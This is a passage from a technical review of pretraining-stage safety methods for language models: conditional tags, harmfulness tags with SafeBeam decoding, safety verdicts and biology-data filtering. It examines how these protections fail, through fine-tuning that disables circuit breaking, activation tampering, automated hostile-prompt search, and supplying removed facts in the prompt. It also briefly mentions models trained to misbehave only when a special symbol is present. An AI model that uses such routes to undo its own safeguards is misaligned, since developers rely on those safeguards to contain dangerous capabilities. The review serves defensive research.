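The protection was much weaker against an adversary with access to the model's internals than against one limited to prompts. Attacks that directly modified the activations weakened this steering about as much as they weakened steering added after training. Castillo and colleagues did not examine attacks that change the weights. Their adversary was trying to cancel a behaviour rather than extract knowledge, so the result concerns how firmly a label controls the output.

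### The untreated model inside the tagged one

The conditional objective has a consequence that Korbak and colleagues' measurements don't address. For a single sentence x, the laws of probability give:

p(x) = p(good) · p(x | good) + p(bad) · p(x | bad)

The left side is the distribution that ordinary pretraining learns, and conditional training learns every term on the right. A perfectly trained tagged model would therefore contain all the information in an ordinary model, sorted into two parts. If it generated its own tags and someone deleted them afterwards, the result would be normal web text with the normal share of insults. A filtered model lacks the second part, except for whatever it can learn from the documents that passed the filter.

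Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), describes conditioning on preferences using Bayes' rule, in which p(x | good) is proportional to p(x) · p(good | x). The scorer's rating, p(good | x), reweights the distribution learned from the web, p(x). Generating under "good" therefore selects from what the model has learned about the web, and nothing in the formula erases the rest.

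If 5% of sentences are "good", with an average toxicity of 0.0011, and the whole corpus averages 0.0141, then the "bad" sentences average roughly 0.0148. That is barely above the ordinary model's average, as expected when the "bad" symbol covers 95% of the text. When asked, the researchers said their models tended to write toxic text under "bad", but they had not systematically compared the models' abilities under the two symbols.

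Readers of the forum post suggested deleting the "bad" token from the model before release. This would make the behavior learned from text tagged "bad" harder to elicit, since someone would have to find a substitute for the token, but it would leave the other weights, which store what the model learned from that text, unchanged.

A tagged model therefore looks a lot like the password-locked models in the previous section, with "bad" as the password. The likeness is an inference from how the two kinds of model are trained, and nobody has shown that they respond alike to fine-tuning. Unlike a password, which is unrelated to the text that follows it, Korbak and colleagues' tags depend on that text. Password-locking also hid skills such as programming, while tagging held back insults and untidy code, which are closer to habits.

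Other work supports the general idea that a model can retain a behaviour but show it only when a symbol is present. Korbak's thesis lists eliciting malicious behaviour among the uses of conditional training, citing a 2024 paper by Hubinger and co-authors. More recently, O'Brien and co-workers trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents describing AIs that misbehave only in a mode marked by a special symbol, and report that this confined the misbehaviour to that mode.

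### The missing recovery test

Korbak and colleagues did not fine-tune a tagged model on harmful text to see how quickly the unwanted behaviour returned. In the nearest experiment, reported in an appendix, they trained a model with toxicity tags for the first half of the budget and without tags for the second, on the same kind of web text. The second half was about 1.6 billion tokens with the toxic passages left in, enough to teach a small model to write insults from scratch. Without a filtered model put through the same training for comparison, it is impossible to tell how much of a change in toxicity came from abilities the model already had and how much from new learning.

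A study would settle the matter if it trained one model on a filtered corpus and another on the same corpus with tags instead of filtering, then put both through the same recovery test. A short search of the literature in December 2026 found no such study. O'Brien and colleagues and Rathi and Radford ran recovery tests on filtered models, but they compared filtering with treatments applied after pretraining. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested models after benign fine-tuning, but they kept the interventions the same and varied when they began, so their design doesn't isolate the effect of tags.

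If someone ran the missing test, the tagged model should recover much faster than the filtered one, perhaps almost immediately. It has already trained on the text, so fine-tuning would only need to teach it to produce under the "good" tag what it already produces under the "bad" one. This prediction rests on the training objective and the results on password-locked models. It is more certain for factual knowledge than for toxicity, because even a filtered model could probably learn to produce toxic text from a few examples.

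The closest published comparison is by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They trained 800-million-parameter models on about 16 billion tokens of general text plus roughly 40 million tokens from each of four sensitive subjects, including virology and cybersecurity. They compared four ways of withholding a subject:

- filtering it out of the corpus;
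- training a filtered model and then teaching it the subject through a small set of extra weights, which a developer can delete;
- a new method called GRAM, which provides an extra module for each subject from the start of pretraining and directs most of the learning about that subject into it;
- an unlearning method applied to a finished model.

They then fine-tuned the models on the withheld subjects. The unlearned model recovered to nearly the level of a model trained on everything, so the unlearning had mostly suppressed the knowledge. The other three recovered far less. In further runs with models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, larger models closed less of the gap with an untreated model of the same size.

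GRAM is relevant to tagging, although the study did not test a tagged model. Like conditional training, it relies on labels and keeps the sensitive text in the training data. But Roland and colleagues used the labels to decide which weights the text would update, sometimes freezing the general weights entirely while the model trained on a sensitive subject. Deleting a module then left a model that was about as hard to retrain as a filtered one. In Korbak and colleagues' method, "good" and "bad" sentences update the same weights, so there is no separate part to delete.

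## Harmfulness tags in a 1.7-billion-parameter model

The models in Korbak and colleagues' experiments had 124 million parameters and never went through safety training. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) added a related kind of tag to the training text of 1.7-billion-parameter models pretrained on 600 billion tokens. The models then went through ordinary safety training and, after that, a round of harmless fine-tuning, so the results show whether pretraining's effects last through later training.

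The tags were one of several changes to the data. Maini and colleagues scored web text for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 5. Another language model rewrote text with scores of 1 to 3 in an educational style. It turned the worst text into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then into moral lessons. For example, a web page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child.

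The rewriting is meant to keep the facts but change the context in which they appear. On nine general benchmarks, a model trained on all of this data averaged 42.9%, and one trained on the raw text averaged 42.8%. This approach therefore aims from the start to suppress harmful behavior rather than remove the capability, and how firmly the suppression holds is an open question.

### A warning scattered through the text

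Two classifiers scored each passage for harmfulness, and the higher score was used. This catches more harmful text but also flags some harmless text. If a passage was classified as unsafe, a program inserted a tag, a special token meaning "potentially unsafe content", at random positions. The number of tags was 5% of the passage's length in tokens, so a 200-token passage would get about ten. Passages classified as safe got none. The model learned to predict the tag like any other token, with no change to the loss function.

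This turns the model into a detector of unsafe text. If the tag has a 5% chance of appearing at each position in unsafe text and never appears in safe text, a perfectly trained model will predict it with this probability:

p(tag | text so far) = 0.05 × p(unsafe | text so far)

A model gives the tag a probability of 5% if it assigns a 100% probability to the text being unsafe, and 2.5% if it assigns a 50% probability.

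Maini and colleagues use this number while the model writes. Their method, SafeBeam, is a version of beam search, which keeps several partial replies going at once and extends each with likely next tokens. SafeBeam then computes the probability that the tag would come next in each extended reply. It discards the half of the replies with the highest tag probabilities and keeps the most probable replies from the rest. If four replies have tag probabilities of 4%, 3%, 0.4% and 0.1%, SafeBeam drops the first two, even if they are otherwise the most probable.

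SafeBeam compares candidates only with each other, so it discards half of them even when the prompt is harmless and keeps the less harmful half even when all of them are harmful. Sam and colleagues, who studied the same tags, also consider a stricter rule for deployed products, which stops the reply as soon as the model produces the tag and substitutes a stock refusal.

Korbak and colleagues conditioned the model's output on a "good" symbol in its input. Maini and colleagues use a separate program, SafeBeam, which chooses between continuations using their tag as a measure of harmfulness, and they have no "good" tag. SafeBeam isn't part of the weights, so anyone who downloads the model can leave it out and sample in the ordinary way, without training anything or knowing that the tag exists.

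An ordinary prompt could still act a little like Korbak and colleagues' "good" symbol, because users' prompts don't contain tags. An unsafe passage of 100 tokens has only about a 0.6% chance (0.95 to the power of 100) of containing no tag, so for a model that has learned this pattern well, a long stretch of untagged text is a sign that the text is safe. This is an inference from how the tags were placed, and neither group tested it. SafeBeam should be unaffected, because it compares candidates that share the same prompt.

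### Attack success at three stages

Maini and colleagues first tested whether the base models would complete the beginnings of harmful texts. After instruction and safety training, they tested the models on four standard sets of harmful requests. They then fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a collection of school-level maths problems, and repeated the harmful-request tests. The table gives the attack success rates.

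| Stage | Standard pretraining | Safety pretraining | Safety pretraining with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.1% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| After safety training | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| After fine-tuning on maths | 38.8% | 23.0% | 8.3% |

Maini and colleagues compare 44% for the standard base model with 11% for their model using SafeBeam. With ordinary sampling, the figures are 44.1% and 28.8%. This is the fairer comparison for weights that anyone can download.

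After safety training, the three versions were almost indistinguishable. But benign fine-tuning on the maths problems brought the harmful behaviour back, so safety training had only suppressed it. A developer who tested the models only before this fine-tuning would see no benefit from the pretraining interventions and would wrongly conclude that the standard model was safe.

With ordinary sampling, the safety-pretrained model's attack success rate rose from 0.7% to 23.0% after fine-tuning on maths, though Maini and colleagues describe the rise in their models as marginal. After this fine-tuning, the standard model's attack success rate was 88% of its base model's, compared with 80% for the safety-pretrained model and 72% for the version with SafeBeam. (These ratios are rough, because the base models faced a different set of prompts.) The fine-tuning undid safety training almost as thoroughly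 in all three, but most of the difference that already existed between the base models remained.

So pretraining on this data made the model less inclined to comply, and that change survived further training better than refusals learned at the end. The attack success rate measures very little about knowledge, because it counts replies that go along with a request even if their content is wrong. These models would often give wrong answers when they complied, since the versions that Maini and colleagues tested scored only 27% to 29% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%.

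It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the tags. In a separate experiment, Maini and colleagues added the rewritten text, the refusals and the moral lessons one after another, and the last model also had an attack success rate of 23.0% after the maths training. Their description of the series doesn't mention tags. If this is the same model as in the middle column of the table, that column shows an untagged model, and the drop from 23.0% to 8.3% reflects both adding tags in pretraining and using SafeBeam to generate text. There would then be no figure for a tagged model with ordinary sampling, the case that matters most for a public release.

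### Tags from the start and tags added later

Maini and colleagues also tested whether a developer could introduce the tags only during instruction training. After fine-tuning on maths, attacks succeeded about 8% of the time against the model with tags in pretraining, and about 30% of the time against a model with standard pretraining and tags only in instruction training.

This agrees with Korbak and colleagues' finding that tags work better when used from the start than when added late, and the late tags here were added even later than in their study. But the two models differed in more than timing. The 8% appears to be the 8.3% from the table, which belongs to a model that also trained on rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons, while the other model had standard pretraining. The model with the 8.3% result was also trained on tags twice, because Maini and colleagues mixed some tagged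 examples into its instruction training to preserve the tag's meaning.

Four results after the same maths training help to put the comparison in proportion:

- standard pretraining, no tags: 38.8%;
- standard pretraining, tags in instruction training: about 30%;
- rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons: 23.0%;
- all of that data, with tags and SafeBeam: 8.3%.

Changing the data alone accounts for a drop of nearly 16 percentage points, and adding tags and SafeBeam accounts for nearly 15 more. No run added tags in pretraining without otherwise changing the corpus, so the results don't show what tags do alone. Maini and colleagues tried tags at 3%, 5% and 10% of positions and found 5% the most effective, but all of these models also trained on the rewritten, refusal and moral-education data.

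Maini and colleagues draw the broader conclusion from the 30% that training applied after pretraining redirects or suppresses harmful capabilities rather than unlearning them. The evidence supports this, but their tags don't remove anything either, because the tagged text still counts toward the loss, as in Korbak and colleagues' method.

### Starting the interventions later

Sam and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier study, varied when the interventions began. They pretrained models of the same size and design on 600 billion tokens, using only text that the classifiers had scored as safe until the interventions began. The interventions started immediately (0%), after 20% or 60% of the tokens, or never (100%). The 100% model therefore trained only on text scored as safe, which amounts to filtering out harmful text throughout pretraining.

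Sam and colleagues used two packages of interventions, one with rewritten text and refusals and another that added the tags and SafeBeam. As in the earlier study, a comparison between ordinary sampling and SafeBeam may therefore also be a comparison between untagged and tagged models. They published the attack success rates as graphs, so the order of the models is easier to read than the exact rates.

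| Test | Best start with ordinary sampling | Best start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After safety training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on maths | about 20% | 0% |
| Automated search for hostile prompts | no clear difference | 20% or 60% |

With SafeBeam, introducing the tag at the start of pretraining gave the lowest attack success in the first three tests. This makes sense if SafeBeam depends on how well the model has learned to predict the tag, since starting immediately gives the model the most training on it. If the tag is introduced 60% of the way through, it appears only in the last 240 billion tokens.

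With ordinary sampling, the best models began with a period of safe text. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may become more durably safe if it learns general knowledge from safe text before the interventions begin. The size of the effect is uncertain because they did not hold the amount of each kind of data constant. As they acknowledge, models with an earlier start also saw more rewritten text and more refusals, which could explain why an early start helps SafeBeam. The result for ordinary sampling is more interesting because models with a somewhat later start did better despite seeing less of this material.

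The last row of the table doesn't fit the pattern. For this test, a program searched for a string of text that, when added to a harmful request, would make each model comply. Under SafeBeam, the models that started at 20% or 60% resisted such strings much better than the one that started at 0%, which surprised Sam and colleagues. The 0% model was the most steerable under ordinary requests, so the start times rank differently on the two measures.

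Starting interventions earlier did not make the models refuse more harmless requests under ordinary sampling, and if anything they complied slightly more often. With SafeBeam, starting earlier led to slightly more refusals of harmless requests, but the replies that complied were more helpful.

#### The model trained only on safe text

The 100% model is the most relevant to whether pretraining interventions remove harmful capabilities. Of the four base models, it had the least exposure to harmful text, but it completed the most harmful prompts with ordinary sampling.

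This result again concerns propensity rather than capability, so it is weaker evidence against filtering than it looks. The test measures whether a model continues a harmful text, and a base model continues whatever it is given unless its training contains some other pattern. The other three models' training data included many examples of a harmful request followed by a refusal, or a dangerous topic followed by an explanation of the danger. The 100% model's data included neither, so it could write a fluent, compliant continuation on a subject it knew little about, and the test would count that as a successful attack.

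Sam and colleagues used a broad definition of harm that covers many sorts of undesirable content. A model can learn much of what it needs to write an insult or a scam email from harmless text, but their result doesn't show that a model trained without virology papers would know any virology. They say their approach would probably need more work to deal with specific capabilities, such as those related to biological weapons or hacking.

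Neither study tested recovery by fine-tuning on harmful text or a harmless stand-in, so neither shows whether the 100% model had more left to learn than the tagged ones.

### Probes on safe and harmful text

Sam and colleagues also recorded the models' final-layer activations at the last token of each of 500 safe and 500 unsafe web passages, and fitted a linear probe to separate the two kinds. They measured the probe's AUC on other passages, repeating the procedure five times. The labels came from safety ratings by GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model.

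Models with an earlier start separated safe from unsafe text better. The effect was slight without tags and larger with them, and the tagged model that started at 0% had the highest AUC of all. The pattern held before and after instruction training. Sam and colleagues found similar trends in the first layer and in the thirteenth, near the middle of the network, although the final layer separated the passages best.

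The training objective nearly guarantees this result for the final layer of a tagged model. A language model scores each possible next token essentially by taking a weighted sum of its final-layer activations. To predict the tag well, it has to arrange those activations so that a weighted sum can distinguish unsafe text from safe text, and a linear probe is also a weighted sum. The labels are related too, since Maini and colleagues had trained one of their two tagging classifiers on ratings from GPT-4o-mini. The high AUC therefore confirms that the models learned the tag. The smaller effect in models trained without tags is more informative about the rewritten text and refusals, because those models had no tag to predict.

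Tagging made harmful text easier for a probe to distinguish. If it had removed the model's knowledge of such text, the probe should have found this harder. The tagged models seem to represent harm more distinctly, which a model needs to do if it is to avoid harm. Sam and colleagues point out that the same separation could help developers monitor a model for undesirable output.

But the probe only measures whether a model recognises harmful text, which it could do without having learned the facts in that text. Probing tagged and untagged models for particular facts would come closer to showing whether tagging removes harmful capabilities or only suppresses them.

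### A verdict after every passage

In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) developed a form of tagging that doesn't need a special decoding program. They divided the pretraining text into passages of around 100 words and labeled each one at the end as either "Safe" or "Unsafe", adding the type of harm if it was unsafe. They put an end-of-text marker after each "Unsafe" label so that the model learned to stop there. They used the same format in instruction training. When the model generates a reply, it labels its own passages and should stop if the reply becomes unsafe.

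Li and colleagues pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model in this way on 100 billion tokens. Attacks succeeded less often on it than on a standard model when they used hostile prompts, when the attacker wrote the start of the model's reply, and after fine-tuning on either harmless or harmful examples. The fine-tuning test comes closer to a recovery test than anything in the two earlier studies, though it doesn't measure how much training full recovery would take. Li and colleagues also assume that an attacker can reach the model only through a company's interface. Someone with the weights could stop the model from producing the verdicts or the end marker.

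Their model also resisted hostile prompts and pre-written openings better than SafeLM, the model that Maini and colleagues released. This may not be a comparison between two kinds of tag, because the description published with SafeLM's weights, locuslab's *SafeLM-1.7B Instruct*, mentions scoring, rewriting and refusal training but no tags.

A smaller experiment by Li and colleagues separates the effect of tagging from the effect of data choice more cleanly. They trained 135-million-parameter models on statements about an invented world of drugs and effects. Stating that drug B leads to heart failure counted as harmless, because a patient might need to know it, but naming a drug in answer to a request for something that causes heart failure counted as harmful. They filtered out every harmful statement, then trained one model on the remaining text and another on the same text with verdicts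 added.

The filtered model could still work out harmful answers by reversing the harmless statements. It gave them in 30.6% of cases when the attacker wrote the opening of the reply, and in 43.2% after harmless fine-tuning. For the model with verdicts, the figures were 7.6% and 2.2%. Both models had trained on the same facts about the drugs, so missing information can't explain the gap. The verdicts, which also appeared in the second model's instruction training, changed how it used those facts.

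Li and colleagues also brought both rates close to zero with a heavier filter, which removed every statement that mentioned a harmful effect. This took away the facts the model would have needed to reverse, but its accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%.

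## Filtering biology texts out of a 6.9-billion-parameter model

Li and colleagues wrote every statement in their invented world, so they knew exactly which ones were harmful. A developer who filters web text has to find the hazardous pages among hundreds of millions of documents, then check whether the model learned the same facts from the remaining pages. O'Brien and colleagues did this for biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with the same design and settings but differently filtered text, then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning. The computing contract for pretraining cost $476,000, which helps explain why so few researchers outside companies have tried this.

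### What the filters took out

Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of English web text, from about 410 million documents, and then on 50 billion tokens of a richer mixture. Nearly a quarter of the data in this second phase, called annealing, came from academic papers. The researchers included an unusually large share of science so that the unfiltered model would know enough biology for filtering to make a visible difference.

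The filter begins with a list of 6,178 technical terms, which another language model compiled from scientific papers that the makers of WMDP-Bio had labelled as related to biological threats. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the corpus, and more than 90% pass at this stage. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, can then screen the rest. A page that tells people to cover their coughs might fail the keyword check because it mentions pathogens, but it would pass the classifier. Building the filter and running both stages on the whole corpus took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train one model.

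The researchers concentrated on two versions:

- The strong filter uses only the keyword list and removes every document that fails it. This cut 8.42% of the web documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents.
- The weak filter treats the web documents in the same way but adds the classifier during annealing, where it cut 4.96% of the documents. The researchers filled the gap with documents that had failed the keyword check but passed the classifier, so that the share of science stayed about the same.

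The two filtered models therefore trained on the same kind of text until the last 50 billion of their 550 billion tokens. Both repeated a little of their text to reach that total, so they trained for as long as the unfiltered model.

The keyword list removes a lot of harmless text. On labelled test documents, it caught 98% of those related to biological threats, but around half of the documents it flagged were unrelated. One discarded web page is a news story about oil prices during the Covid pandemic. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure the error rate on the real corpus, because labelling enough of it would have been very difficult. They infer from the trained models' poor knowledge of biological threats that the filter caught enough.

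The list removed roughly 35 million web documents, with little harm to the model's other abilities. On MMLU, the unfiltered model scored 44.9%, the weak-filter model 44.8% and the strong-filter model 43.2%. Averaged over MMLU and three tests of reading and everyday reasoning, their scores were 56.1%, 57.9% and 55.5%, respectively. Korbak and colleagues' filters did more damage, but those filters discarded three quarters of the training documents. O'Brien and colleagues think developers should worry more about filtering too little than too much.

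### Guessing from the answer options

WMDP-Bio has 1,273 questions, and a model can answer many of them correctly without knowing any virology. Always choosing the longest option scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues gave three larger language models the options without the questions, and the models scored between 50% and 55%. All three chose the right answer to 405 questions, whereas three models guessing independently at random would all have been right on about 20. The researchers called these 405 the shortcut questions and the other 868 the robust questions.

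| Model | All questions | Shortcut questions | Robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% |
| Weak filter | 41.16% | 56.79% | 33.87% |
| Strong filter | 39.91% | 49.14% | 34.68% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Leaving out the shortcut questions lowers every model's score but barely changes the filter's relative effect. On the full test, the unfiltered model scores 27.8 points above chance and the strong-filter model scores 14.9 points above, or 54% as much. On the 868 robust questions, the margins are 18.2 and 9.7 points, or 53%. A margin of 9.7 points on that many questions is much too large to be luck. If these scores measured only knowledge of the facts, the strong filter would have removed a little under half of it.

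But a model with general knowledge of biology can also often rule out implausible options, even if the fact being tested never appeared in its training data. So the researchers took 1,076 questions that make sense without the options and left the options out of the prompt. They calculated the probability the model assigned to each of the four answers as a continuation of the question, corrected for length, and counted the most probable one as the model's choice.

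EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, reported the results in *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, a description it published with the weights. Without the answer options, the unfiltered model scored 36.34%, the weak-filter model 26.77% and the strong-filter model 24.44%. A model that guessed on this many questions would usually score within 2.6 points of 25%, so both filtered models did no better than guessing.

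This version of the test is also less sensitive. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of similar size, gets 72% on the full test but only 46% without the options. The unfiltered model was only 11 points above chance, so the test might miss a small amount of knowledge left in the filtered models. This test alone would not support a reading as favorable as mine.

Together, the two versions suggest that filtering removed nearly all the specific facts the unfiltered model could recall unaided, but left the filtered model enough general biology knowledge to narrow down a list of options.

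A much lighter filter used both stages throughout and removed only documents that the classifier rated as more likely hazardous than not, or 0.94% of the web documents and 2.02% of the annealing documents. EleutherAI reports that this model scored 38.02% on the robust questions and 29.37% without options. The lighter filter thus achieved more than half of the strong filter's effect on both measures while removing about a ninth as many web documents. Much of the relevant knowledge apparently came from a small set of documents, with the rest spread thinly over many others.

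The filtered models might also have done badly because they had less training on multiple-choice questions, some of which the filter had removed along with the biology. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues trained two models on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice examples, which they first filtered with the keyword list. On the robust questions, the unfiltered model rose from 43.55% to 45.62% and the weak-filter model from 33.87% to 35.83%. (Scores for the same model vary by up to about a point between the published tables.) Both models gained about two points, so the gap between them stayed at just under ten points.

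This check is also mild evidence against suppression. Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models usually regained their hidden ability in every subject after training on only one. If the weak-filter model's knowledge of virology had been suppressed in a similar way, training on other subjects might have restored some of it.

### Recovery by fine-tuning

For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues gave the unfiltered model two safeguards of the kind developers add after pretraining. Circuit breaking trains a small set of extra weights to scramble the model's activations on text about the forbidden subject and leave its activations on other text unchanged. The second safeguard adds latent adversarial training, in which an adversary alters the activations during training to draw the knowledge out, to make the safeguard resistant to such interference.

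The models with these safeguards answered fewer questions correctly than the filtered models did. On the robust questions, EleutherAI reports scores of 29.49% with circuit breaking and 27.42% with the combination, compared with 35.37% for the strong filter. These scores alone would suggest that circuit breaking removes more knowledge than filtering does.

Attacks through the prompt were also inconclusive. Circuit breaking resisted them better than filtering when the prompt included 16 other questions with their answers, but filtering did better on average when a program searched for text that would draw out correct answers.

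Benign fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly disabled both versions of circuit breaking, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. The same fine-tuning did not change the filtered models' scores. This difference matters to companies that release weights, because customers could undo circuit breaking by accident when they adapt a model to their own documents.

In the harder test, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the 24,453 papers that WMDP-Bio's creators had labelled as related to biological threats. Two passes through the papers took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The researchers repeated this attack four times in two forms. WMDP-Bio's questions come from the same collection of papers.

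Every model's score rose. The models with circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered model's level early in the training, while the filtered models were still noticeably below it at the end. O'Brien and colleagues published these results as curves without stating the final scores, so the size of the improvement is only roughly known. On the test without answer options, the filtered models started at about 25% and finished below the unfiltered model on a graph whose scale ends at 45%, so they gained less than 20 points.

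The rise doesn't show that the knowledge was hidden in the weights, because the papers contain answers to the questions and the model could have learned them there. Deeb and Roger designed their test to avoid this ambiguity. The remaining gap is more informative, because it shows that 305 million tokens of well-chosen papers did not fully replace what the unfiltered model had gained from pretraining.

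The filtered models needed more than 305 million tokens to catch up, but the attack ended too early to show how many more. The study also has no separate model known to have had no training on the subject, because the filtered models are themselves the closest thing to one. It therefore can't give the ratio that would distinguish complete removal from nearly complete removal. Its results do distinguish both from circuit breaking, which failed under training that could teach the model little or no virology.

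O'Brien and colleagues estimate that filtering improves on earlier safeguards by more than a factor of ten. They reviewed ten earlier studies that used fine-tuning to recover biology knowledge from models with at least a billion parameters, where the longest run was 3,000 steps. They acknowledge that the comparison is loose, because the studies used different models and data and some earlier attacks ran for longer than necessary. Still, there is little doubt that the older methods are weak. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known unlearning methods on WMDP-Bio and found that none could prevent relearning once the attacker had tried enough settings.

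#### Other ways of restoring the knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues also tested an attack using documents that the filter had removed, choosing the 80,000 annealing documents that their classifier had rated most hazardous. For the same number of tokens, these raised scores less than the scientific papers did, especially when the models could not see the answer options. The researchers expect that the difference would shrink if an attacker had everything the filter removed. From the web text alone, the filter removed about 1,400 times as many documents as there are papers in the collection.

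The filtered models resisted one kind of tampering less well than models trained with circuit breaking. The attack adjusts a model's activations until the model answers a set of practice questions correctly, then applies the same adjustment to new questions. It was surprisingly effective against the filtered models when the questions listed possible answers, but ineffective when they didn't. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the adjustment taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice questions. If it had uncovered stored facts, it should have helped in both versions of the test.

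In another experiment, the researchers had a language model rewrite the scientific papers with false information, and mixed the results into the annealing text of strong-filter models. They hoped that learning wrong answers would make the right ones harder to learn. The false papers slowed recovery slightly on multiple-choice questions but gave no convincing benefit overall, and they often raised the models' scores. Text full of errors shouldn't teach correct virology, and the researchers think it instead made the models more familiar with biological language, which helped them exploit patterns in the questions. So a gain of a few points on WMDP-Bio after training on either false or real papers isn't necessarily a gain in knowledge.

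Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it more resistant to example questions in the prompt and to changes in its activations. Circuit breaking added little or no resistance to fine-tuning.

### When the prompt contains the answer

The open-book test described earlier shows that filtering leaves a model largely able to use information in the prompt. With the abstract of the relevant paper in the prompt, the filtered models did almost as well as the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that models do best when they combine information in the prompt with knowledge stored in their weights, and the filtered models had less of that knowledge.

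Suppose a filtered model has to pick which of four proteins a virus uses to enter cells. If it never trained on a paper about the virus, it has to guess. But when the prompt includes an abstract that names the protein, the model only needs to find the relevant sentence and match it to an option. Filtering doesn't prevent this, because the model can learn to read scientific English from the 90% of documents that remain.

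This test of reasoning is fairly easy, because the researchers asked for questions that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. Success shows that the filtered models can still read and apply a statement about biology, but not that they could combine findings from several papers or plan an experiment. Models of this size probably couldn't do much of that even without filtering. But the method gives no reason to expect that it would weaken such skills in a larger model, since a model can learn them from other sciences.

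Circuit breaking has the opposite strengths. It disrupts the model's processing of the forbidden subject, wherever the information comes from, so filtered models with circuit breaking often failed the questions even when the abstract gave the answer. The two methods complement each other as long as an attacker can only write prompts.

Filtering and circuit breaking stopped complementing each other when the researchers fine-tuned the models and then supplied the abstracts, probably because fine-tuning disables circuit breaking and the abstracts then provide the facts that the filter removed. No defence withstood this combination of attacks, and someone who downloads the weights can carry out both.

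A filtered model can still use the removed information if given it, which can be an advantage for a company that keeps its weights private. O'Brien and colleagues point out that such a company could connect the filtered model to a database of sensitive biology for trusted users only. O'Brien has also suggested training a second version of the model on the removed text and offering it to registered scientists, while everyone else uses the filtered version.

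### A small attack on a small model

The most obvious objection is that 10,000 steps is not many. The attack used about 0.06% as many tokens as pretraining. It took about 17 hours on two GPUs, or 34 GPU-hours, while pretraining one model took more than 15,000 GPU-hours. O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands more at very little extra cost.

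They reply that suitable text is probably harder to get than computing power. They call their models tamper-resistant rather than tamper-robust because they don't expect filtering to withstand unlimited training on good data, but they hope it will be enough against people who have little data. That hope is reasonable if the attacker is a careless amateur, but much less reasonable if it is a well-funded group with its own biologists.

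WMDP-Bio is also only a proxy for the ability to cause harm. It tests knowledge of facts related to biological threats, but causing harm would also take practical skills such as interpreting images, using tools and working in a laboratory. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that working with harmless material allowed them to publish their models and most of their methods. They withheld the filtered-out documents.

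The researchers also took the filter's keywords from the same collection of papers that supplied the test questions, so they knew unusually well what to remove. A developer concerned about real threats would have no such collection of relevant papers and no public test to check the result. Because nearly all their examples were scientific papers, the researchers had some rewritten as lectures, articles and exams to prepare the classifier for other kinds of text. It is unknown how much this would help with a less well-defined subject.

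The models were also small and had no instruction training. The researchers stopped pretraining at 550 billion tokens, once the unfiltered model had passed 50% on the full test. OLMo-2 7B, an existing model of about the same size, scores 67%. A more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from what it does know. O'Brien and colleagues agree that larger models need testing to see how the effect changes with scale. In Roland and colleagues' experiments, larger filtered models were relatively harder to restore, which is encouraging, but those models had at most 5 billion parameters.

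How much a model can infer about filtered material depends on the subject. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) examined Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences with hazardous ones left out. Without fine-tuning, linear probes on its activations predicted the effects of mutations and the virulence of viruses about as well as probes on a model trained without filtering. Genetic sequences share patterns across organisms, so a model can learn a good deal about the missing sequences from the remaining ones. The name of a specific protein or the result of a specific experiment is harder to infer, which may be why filtering works better on the facts in WMDP-Bio. O'Brien and colleagues expect filtering to work for precise knowledge but not for tendencies such as toxicity.

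Finally, as the researchers say, the attacks give only a lower bound on what someone could recover. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* supports this with an experiment that altered the same models' weights without changing their outputs, and then fine-tuned them. The altered strong-filter model ended up 8.7 percentage points higher on held-out questions than the original strong-filter model. An altered unfiltered model ended up 17.3 points lower than its original. Before any attack, filtering had made a difference of 8 or 9 points on the robust questions. So the arrangement of the weights can affect recovery as much as filtering affected the initial scores, and one attack on one version of a model can't show how resistant it is.

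Adding reverse training to filtering can make a capability harder to recover than filtering alone does. Glarou and Jaggi found that the combination more than doubled the text needed for recovery at every model size they tried.

The researchers have described their result with varying confidence. In the University of Oxford's announcement of the study, Stephen Casper, who led the attacks, said the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The recovery curves don't support a claim that strong, because the filtered models did improve with further training.

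O'Brien has since become much more cautious about filtering, and by autumn 2026 was worried that companies were treating it as a robust solution. The study had found that attackers can still get around filtering by fine-tuning a public model on relevant text or putting that text in the prompt. O'Brien now thinks the study made filtering seem too effective by concentrating on what it achieves, and should have emphasised more that filtering fails to protect models whose weights are public.

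O'Brien also reconsidered an argument from a footnote in the study that a model connected to a search tool would give an attacker little extra help, because the attacker could use the search tool directly. This seemed reasonable in mid-2025, when people mostly used models as chatbots. By late 2026, AI agents were helping O'Brien a great deal with programming, even though O'Brien already knew how to program. An attacker who has the right papers could likewise benefit from a model that can work with those papers. O'Brien expects aggressive filtering to help for a while and then fail as models improve. O'Brien therefore wants developers of open models to invest in methods that stop a model from learning a dangerous subject or reasoning about it, even when someone supplies the material.

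## Filtering medical text token by token

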